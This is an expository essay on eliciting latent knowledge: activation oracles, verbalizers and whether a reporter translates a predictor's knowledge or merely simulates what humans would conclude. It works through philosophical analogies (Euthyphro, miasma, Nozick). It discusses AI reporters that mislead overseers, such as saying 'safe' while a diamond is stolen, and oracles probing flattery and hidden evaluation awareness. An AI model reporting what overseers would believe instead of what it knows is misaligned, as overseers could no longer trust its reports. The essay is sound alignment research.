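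Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had another model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the later part that was hard to answer from the words of the earlier part but might be answerable from the target's activations. With this and three other changes, the score on their new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance.

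They also found that an oracle can pick up information that its stated answer doesn't show. In one task, the original oracle had to say whether a model was flattering its user. It nearly always said "no", so its accuracy was 50%. But the relative strength of "yes" and "no" in its output separated flattering cases from the others with an AUROC of 0.83.

For open questions, Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the oracle ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight agree. On the Taboo models, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept only 19.4% of the cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the overseers would get about 183 correct answers, 11 wrong ones, and no answer in the other 806. This method removes guesses that vary from one attempt to the next, but not mistakes the oracle makes every time. The 94.3% could be measured only because the secret words were known.

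### Whose knowledge the reader reports

Even when a reader gives the right answer, the answer may come from its own knowledge rather than the target's. If the activations show only that a text is about France, a reader asked for the capital can answer "Paris" whether or not the target has that knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a system can do well on a common type of test without access to the target's internals. It also finds that descriptions often reflect the reader's knowledge more than the target's, and that readers may fail when the two models' knowledge differs, which is the case that matters for ELK.

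Karvonen and colleagues' oracle starts as a copy of the target from before the secret was added. Because the two share most of their knowledge, an ordinary factual question can't show whose knowledge the oracle's answer came from. Asking about the planted secret can show that the answer came from the target, provided the oracle has no other way to guess it.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version of this test. Its readers are "verbalizers", which describe activations in words. It applies one verbalizer to three Taboo models that are made from the same base model and given the same text, and the verbalizer gives a different answer for each. Since the text and the verbalizer are the same, the difference must come from the targets' activations. A similar test for the vault would need two plans that lead to identical sensor readings but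 different fates for the diamond. However, the Taboo secrets are ordinary words, so the test doesn't show that a reader could put a fact into human concepts if the target represented it in quite different ones.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) takes another approach to guessing by using separate models to read the activations and answer the question. The first model reconstructs a text from the activations without seeing the question, and the second answers from that text alone, so people can see what the answer was based on. But if the reconstruction is only a faithful copy of the target's input, the second model has no more information than a person watching the camera.

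A reader can also miss a fact that the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether the activations contain a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. So if an oracle doesn't mention a theft, that is only weak evidence that the target doesn't represent one. A probe could show that the information is present, but training it again requires cases where someone knows the truth.

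*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, with direct access to the model's internal states, instead of a separate reader. This reduces the risk that the reader lacks knowledge the model has. But if the labels come from people who can be fooled, they would still reward the persona for agreeing with those people.

Researchers are already using oracles to ask about a model's beliefs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses one to ask whether the target believes it is being tested or is in real use. The researchers present the two options in both orders and average the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last. Averaging corrects for the order, but not for an oracle that guesses from the text, because a prompt that looks like a test to the target may also look like one to the oracle. The clearest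 check would use a target whose belief differs from what its prompt suggests, and the researchers would need to establish that belief without the oracle.

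## Whether a true answer is just what humans would conclude

The researchers in these experiments could score a probe or an oracle because they already had the right answers. Nobody has those answers for a vault plan that no person can follow. The counterfactual observation standard defines the right answer in such cases as what humans would conclude if they could observe the situation better. Under this definition, a reporter that always answers correctly will always give the conclusions those humans would reach, so the difference between translating and simulating may seem to disappear.

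### The argument that the two reporters are one

In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. "The diamond is in the room" means that suitably placed humans would conclude that it is.
2. When the predictor is right about the room, a direct translator gives the true answer.
3. So it gives the answer that suitably placed humans would reach.
4. A reporter that gives the answer suitably placed humans would reach is a better human simulator.
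5. So a direct translator is a better human simulator.

In the earlier notation, J_b(q, o_b(z)) and T(q, z) are both the right answer, so they are equal.

Step 4 doesn't distinguish between what a reporter answers and how it reaches that answer. A better human simulator predicts readings and then works out what a person would conclude from them. Another reporter can reach the same answers without doing either. Suppose two pupils add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in turn, and the other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050. If they had to add the numbers up to a million, the first would almost certainly make a mistake, while the second would have hardly any more work to do.

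Two reporters can likewise agree on every plan that anyone has checked and then disagree on a new one. If a plan includes drugging the inspectors, the simulator's answer follows the inspectors' muddled conclusion and the translator's doesn't. Developers might test for this by altering the part of the predictor's state that represents the inspectors and leaving the part about the diamond alone. If the answer about the diamond changes, the reporter was relying on its view of the inspectors. (A reporter with its own built-in model of people might pass this test and still be a simulator.)

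Step 1 has a different problem, because "suitably placed" can mean two things. If developers define it in ordinary terms, such as having twelve cameras, a scale and five years of study, then machines that replace everything in the room can fool people who meet the definition, and step 1 is false. If it means "placed so as to get it right", step 1 holds, but a simulator has no definite situation to simulate. Xu's human who knew what was really going on fits this second meaning. The argument works only if the same condition guarantees the truth at step 3 and is one a system can simulate at step 4, and nobody has described such a condition.

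### Which side explains the other

Even if the diamond is there exactly when ideally placed humans would conclude that it is, we can still ask which fact explains the other. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an action is pious if and only if the gods love it. Socrates thinks the gods love such actions because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks the gods' love is what makes them pious.

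The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this disagreement the Euthyphro contrast. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* gives his general form of the claim that both men accept:

x is F ↔ S judges that x is F, under certain conditions.

The double arrow means that each side holds whenever the other does. It leaves open which side holds because of the other. Wright calls this the order of determination, and it is what Socrates and Euthyphro dispute.

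Colour is the usual example for Euthyphro's side. Wright's conditions for judging a colour are ordinary. The surface is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in the light of a cloudy summer noon. The observer is attentive, has normal eyesight and the concept of the colour, and has no doubt that these conditions hold. Being red may be nothing more than being judged red under these conditions. Shape is the usual example for Socrates' side, because whether a surface is square doesn't depend on how it looks, and even a judgement made in the best conditions can be wrong.

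Like an object's shape, the diamond's location seems not to depend on what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes realism about everyday objects as including the claim that the moon's being spherical doesn't depend on what anyone says or thinks about it. Realists accept that a table may be square because a carpenter made it so. Similarly, the diamond is in the vault because people put it there, but whether it is still there doesn't depend on their opinions.

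The way people choose better observing conditions also supports Socrates' side. A second camera is an improvement, unlike a hypnotist, because it makes people's conclusions depend more closely on where the diamond is. Anyone who thinks those conclusions determine where the diamond is can't give this explanation. A defender of the definition might say that the better-placed humans should have watched the machines replace the diamond. That is a sensible repair, but it works because people who watched would know the diamond was gone.

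Wright's 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism* describes realism as a mixture of modesty and presumption. Realism is modest in holding that the beliefs of actual people don't settle which opinions are true, and presumptuous in holding that people can arrive at the right concepts for much of the truth. The vault example relies on both, since the diamond can be gone while everyone believes it is safe, and people still understand what "gone" means. But the modest part, as worded, is only about actual people, so someone could accept it and still hold that truth depends on what possible people with better instruments would conclude.

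### When looking changes the fact

The chameleon problem is a further difficulty for that position. Suppose a red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. Someone has to turn on the light to judge its colour properly, but in the light the chameleon turns green. It was red in the dark, yet nobody in good viewing conditions would have judged it red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a problem for reading the right-hand side of Wright's equation as "if the conditions held, S would judge that x is F".

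The same thing can happen in the vault. Say a thief has the diamond but will put it back the moment an inspector arrives, and no inspector is coming. The diamond is gone. People in a condition that included an inspector would conclude, correctly, that it was on its pedestal. The definition therefore gives "safe" although nobody has made a mistake. (A plan that reacts to an imagined microphone raised much the same difficulty for Maxwell's Predict+.)

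One repair is to put the condition first, so that if humans are in condition b, the diamond is there exactly when they conclude that it is. The thief is no longer a counterexample, because he returns the diamond whenever the condition holds. But this version doesn't define the true answer when humans are not in condition b, which are the cases developers wanted a definition for.

### How people's use of a word comes in

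Christiano and colleagues mostly write as if Socrates were right. They describe the direct translator as reporting what the human "should believe". It uses two correspondences, one from the predictor's net to reality and one from reality to the human's net, and neither involves anyone's conclusion.

But they also need to say when a model understands a question, and they accept that it is enough for the model to predict people's answers to almost any hypothetical question that would clarify the terms. This can look like a concession to the collapse argument. If understanding "diamond" consists in predicting what people would say, perhaps a true answer about the diamond is also a prediction of what people would say.

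A human simulator predicts what a person would say after seeing sensor readings, so its prediction includes the person's guess about what happened. No such guess is needed when the question itself states what happened. For example, if someone is asked, "If a thief left with the real diamond and put a fake in its place, would the diamond still be in the room?", the answer "no" shows only how they use the words. A system could use answers like this to learn what "diamond" refers to, and then use its own model of the room to find out where the diamond is.

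Philosophers have worked out versions of this idea for colour. Philip Pettit, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that the concept of red "hooks on to that property, whichever it is, that evokes red sensations" in normal conditions. That property may turn out to be some way of reflecting light. Richard Holton similarly argues that concepts, not properties, depend on human responses. So human eyesight may have determined which property "red" stands for, but "that rose is red" is still about the rose. In the same way, astronomers' use of the word "Neptune" fixed which planet it names, but a sentence about Neptune's moons isn't about astronomers.

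Pettit and Frank Jackson add that a word may not refer to any property, because observers may not converge on a single one. A human word could fail to refer in this way when nothing in the AI's best model corresponds to the concept.

A reporter that used only the first kind of question would describe a plan's outcome to a simulated person and pass on that person's answer. The description would have to be true and in terms the person understands, and writing such a description is the job that a translator was supposed to do. A standard that refers to a human who knows what is going on therefore relies on translation and can't replace it.

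### Miasma and the poisoner

Christiano and colleagues test their view on a word from a mistaken theory. In their example, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its overseers attribute flu outbreaks to miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party. If miasma is the overseers' only explanation for this pattern, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern and the overseers' word has come to refer to it.

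At another party, a poisoner gets hold of the guest list and poisons everyone on it. The overseers see the same pattern and again infer miasma. This time the AI should say there was none, because the poisoner has only reproduced the pattern that miasma usually explains. How people use the word "miasma" determines what it refers to, but they are still wrong about whether it was there.

Now suppose the better observing condition includes a century of medical research. The better-placed humans no longer believe in miasma at all.

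| What made the guests ill | Overseers who believe in miasma | The same people after learning about viruses | Answer that Christiano and colleagues want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | "miasma" | "no miasma" | "miasma" |
| Poison | "miasma" | "no miasma" | "no miasma" |

Neither group's answers match the last column. The better-informed people are right about medicine, but an overseer who hears "no miasma" after the first party may conclude that nothing was spreading. Extra knowledge has changed what "miasma" means to the person answering, but the person asking still uses the word in the old way.

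The miasma example is limited evidence. Christiano and colleagues say they would never accept a case about miasma as a convincing failure of a training strategy, because the overseers' concept of it is too poorly defined to make the right answer unambiguous. "Diamond" is much better defined, and years of study would be unlikely to change what people mean by it.

### When a system counts as knowing

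The same separation between a word and the fact it refers to appears in the tests that Christiano and colleagues use for knowledge. To show that a model gave answer A while knowing that A′ was better, they look for a case with all of these features:

1. The question is plainly about something in the world, Z, both in this case and in all the relevant training cases.
2. A and A′ are very different answers.
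3. Z has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them.
4. The model understands how the human talks about Z, including in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly where the human can determine Z, if that lowered its loss.
5. Z matters to the model's task, so that the best output would be different if Z were different.
6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably goes with Z, and this is part of why the model does well.
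7. In this particular case, that feature makes the model's output score much better than it would if A were the better answer.

A theft in which a convincing fake replaces the diamond has all seven features. Z is the diamond's absence, and the predictor forecasts the video correctly because it has represented the swap. Only the third and fourth features concern what people understand or say. The others concern the question's subject, the answers and what the computation does.

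The list isn't a definition, and until someone solves the problem, Christiano and colleagues leave the final verdict to human judgement. But the people who judge an imagined case read a full description of it, including everything hidden from its overseers, so they are like someone who has heard that the thief left with the diamond.

The questions have to be narrow. They must already mean something to the person asking and have an answer that would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. This second condition again refers to a better-informed human, but only to determine which questions a reporter has to answer.

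Developers most need to learn from narrow questions why a scene looks normal. If a camera appears to show people going about their lives, the data may come from somewhere other than the camera, the camera may be pointing at a film, or the figures may be automata or actors. Any of these could have looked like almost anything, so they look normal only because someone deliberately made them look that way. The reporter doesn't have to explain how this was done, as long as it doesn't claim that the people are there and well.

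Christiano and colleagues also consider an AI that makes a strawberry from scratch. There is no clear answer to whether the result is really a strawberry, and they don't require one. It is much clearer that the thing didn't grow on a plant that grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a time before the AI did anything unusual. Whether it counts as a strawberry may depend only on what people would decide to call it after thinking it over. The definition is therefore most plausible for a question that narrow elicitation leaves out.

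### Many dictionaries fit the labels

A guarantee that the reporter only translates would not determine which dictionary it uses. Training compares its answers with human labels, so any dictionary that produces matching answers will pass. Suppose the predictor's state has a million yes-or-no features, each independently on or off with equal probability. After 10 labelled cases, about 1,000,000/2¹⁰ ≈ 977 of them will match the labels for "diamond present" by chance. After 40 cases, the expected number is less than one millionth.

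More labels rule out features that match the labels by accident, but not a feature that represents what the labellers would think, because that feature matches every time. Logicians distinguish truth under some interpretation from truth under the intended one, and labels alone may guarantee only the first.

A translator between two human languages gets corrections from speakers of both, but a reporter translating for the predictor gets no corrections from it. People who study the insides of networks could supply some of the missing evidence, for example by labeling what particular parts of the predictor represent, or by recording when a feature first appeared in training and which data produced it. A reporter trained on their labels would at least have to take account of the predictor's structure, though it could copy their systematic mistakes.

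### Tracking the truth

In *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), Abram Demski treats the whole problem as one of meaning. A map has a scale and a key that connect it to the land. Beliefs are supposed to correspond to the world in some similar way. But saying that "the moon is made of blue cheese" is true if and only if the moon is made of blue cheese doesn't help much, because it gives us neither the scale nor the key for beliefs.

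Demski imagines Alice trying to judge whether Bob's beliefs are true. She can only compare them with her own, and to do that she must first translate both into a shared language, as when "left" and "right" are translated into "west" and "east". A commenter replies that this explains agreement between Alice and Bob, but not whether either of them is right about the world.

To tie knowledge more closely to the world, Demski uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's account, on which someone knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Demski reads the last two conditions as claims about probability. For example, a predictor that has seen the first domino in a row fall expects the last one to fall too. If someone reached in and held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so it would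 not count as knowing under a test based on interventions. Conditional probabilities avoid this result, because a standing last domino is good evidence that the first was never pushed.

Overseers then want a high correlation between a fact and the reporter's statement of it. Demski also proposes that a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks that event. By this measure, when a simulator says "safe" in easy cases, its answer means equally that the diamond is there and that people would think so. Only cases where people would be wrong about the diamond can separate the two meanings. Demski warns that a correlation in training may not last once the system is in use. One reason it might not is that a planner may be looking for errors to exploit.

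### Four combinations of error

So far, the predictor has mostly been right. To compare the standard with translation fairly, we also need cases where the predictor is wrong. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond, so the true answer is "gone". The last column sorts the 100 thefts from the example with the camera and the scale.

| Predictor's view of the theft | Humans in condition b, given the true readings | Better human simulator | Direct translator | Thefts in the example |
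|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right: "gone" | "gone" | "gone" | 80 |
| Right | Wrong: "safe" | "safe" | "gone" | 18 |
| Wrong | Right: "gone" | "safe" | "safe" | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong: "safe" | "safe" | "safe" | 2 |

The collapse argument fails in the second row for any condition that people can actually describe, because the translator is right there and the better-placed humans are not.

In the third row, people with a real scale would see it move, but the simulator never receives that reading. It uses the predictor's forecast, and a predictor that has missed the thief forecasts that the scale stays still. If w is the real state of the vault, the correct answer under this standard is J_b(q, o_b(w)), but the simulator can only give J_b(q, o_b(z)). Its answers are therefore subject to the predictor's errors, through the forecast readings, as well as the human's.

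The table is based on the assumption that a predictor that is right about the theft also forecasts the right readings. But a predictor might be right about the theft and wrong about the scale. The simulator would then answer "safe", even though the predictor and people with the real scale were both right. Errors can also cancel. If the predictor forecasts a false alarm when there was really a silent theft, the simulated human will correctly say "gone".

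The translator also inherits the predictor's errors, as the last two rows show, and its dictionary may be faulty. If bad translation hides a fraction t of the 98 thefts that the predictor recognises, the translator misses 2 + 98t thefts in all. The better simulator misses 20, so the translator does worse when t is above 18/98, or about 18%.

### What can be said for the standard

That comparison needs a value for t, and nobody can measure t without a definition of correct translation. *ELK Thought Dump* shows how hard it is to find such a definition. One idea is that a model of a hurricane is like a toy train set, in that its parts affect one another as the parts of the real hurricane do. To find the predictor's thoughts about a hurricane, developers would look for computations with the same pattern of cause and effect as the human's model. But reasoning often goes from effect to cause. A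 detective sees a footprint and then infers that someone walked by, even though the walker caused the footprint.

Another idea is to take a probability distribution over both the predictor's computations and events described in human words, and to translate a computation into the probability of each event given that computation. Demski finds this remarkably plausible if the distribution is good enough. But such a distribution would already have to relate human words to every way the AI might represent the world. It would also have to avoid working out consequences of a plan that the predictor hasn't worked out, and Demski doesn't know how to build in exactly the right amount of ignorance.

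The counterfactual observation standard is easier to state. Demski even gives a version of it that, in one sense, no reporter can beat. Let P_h be the probabilities of an ideal human reasoner, and let the reporter answer question X with p = P_h(X | trace), where the trace is the full record of the predictor's computation. If some other reporter gives r instead, then

expected squared error of r = expected squared error of p + expected value of (p − r)².

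The last term is never negative, so the human can't expect r to do better. The ideal human would already have taken into account any good argument for trusting r. If r did better anyway, the human could only regard it as luck.

But both expectations use the human's own probabilities. Suppose p is 0.9 for "the diamond is safe" and r is 0.2. The human then expects errors of 0.09 for p and 0.58 for r. If the diamond is safe in only 20% of such cases, the average errors are 0.65 and 0.16, so the distrusted reporter is much more accurate. Demski concedes that the result is little comfort to anyone who doubts human reasoning, and calls the proposal a bit absurd because it amounts to asking people to look at the predictor and see what they can work out.

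The collapse argument also comes closest to succeeding in this version, because the human examines the predictor's computation itself instead of some readings. If that human learns to read the computation, a simulation of the human contains a translator, and its answers may agree with T wherever the computation determines an answer. Developers can't train on these answers, because perfect inference of this kind is impossible in practice.

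A practical advantage of this standard is that developers can partly check it for the conditions they can create. Suppose they label 1,000 plans under condition b, then choose 50 at random and study them for much longer with more instruments. If 3 of the 50 labels change, they can estimate that about 6% of all the labels would change, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 17%. This estimate leaves out mistakes that the longer study also misses. Developers have no similar way to sample correct translations of plans that nobody understands.

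A stricter defender might say that an error no possible study could reveal isn't an error. A reply under *ELK Thought Dump* points out that some pragmatists take knowledge to be whatever the scientific community eventually agrees on. This view would rule out on principle any counterexample in which the predictor knows something beyond human science. An attack that science never uncovered would then no longer count against a training method, even though the thief would still have the diamond.
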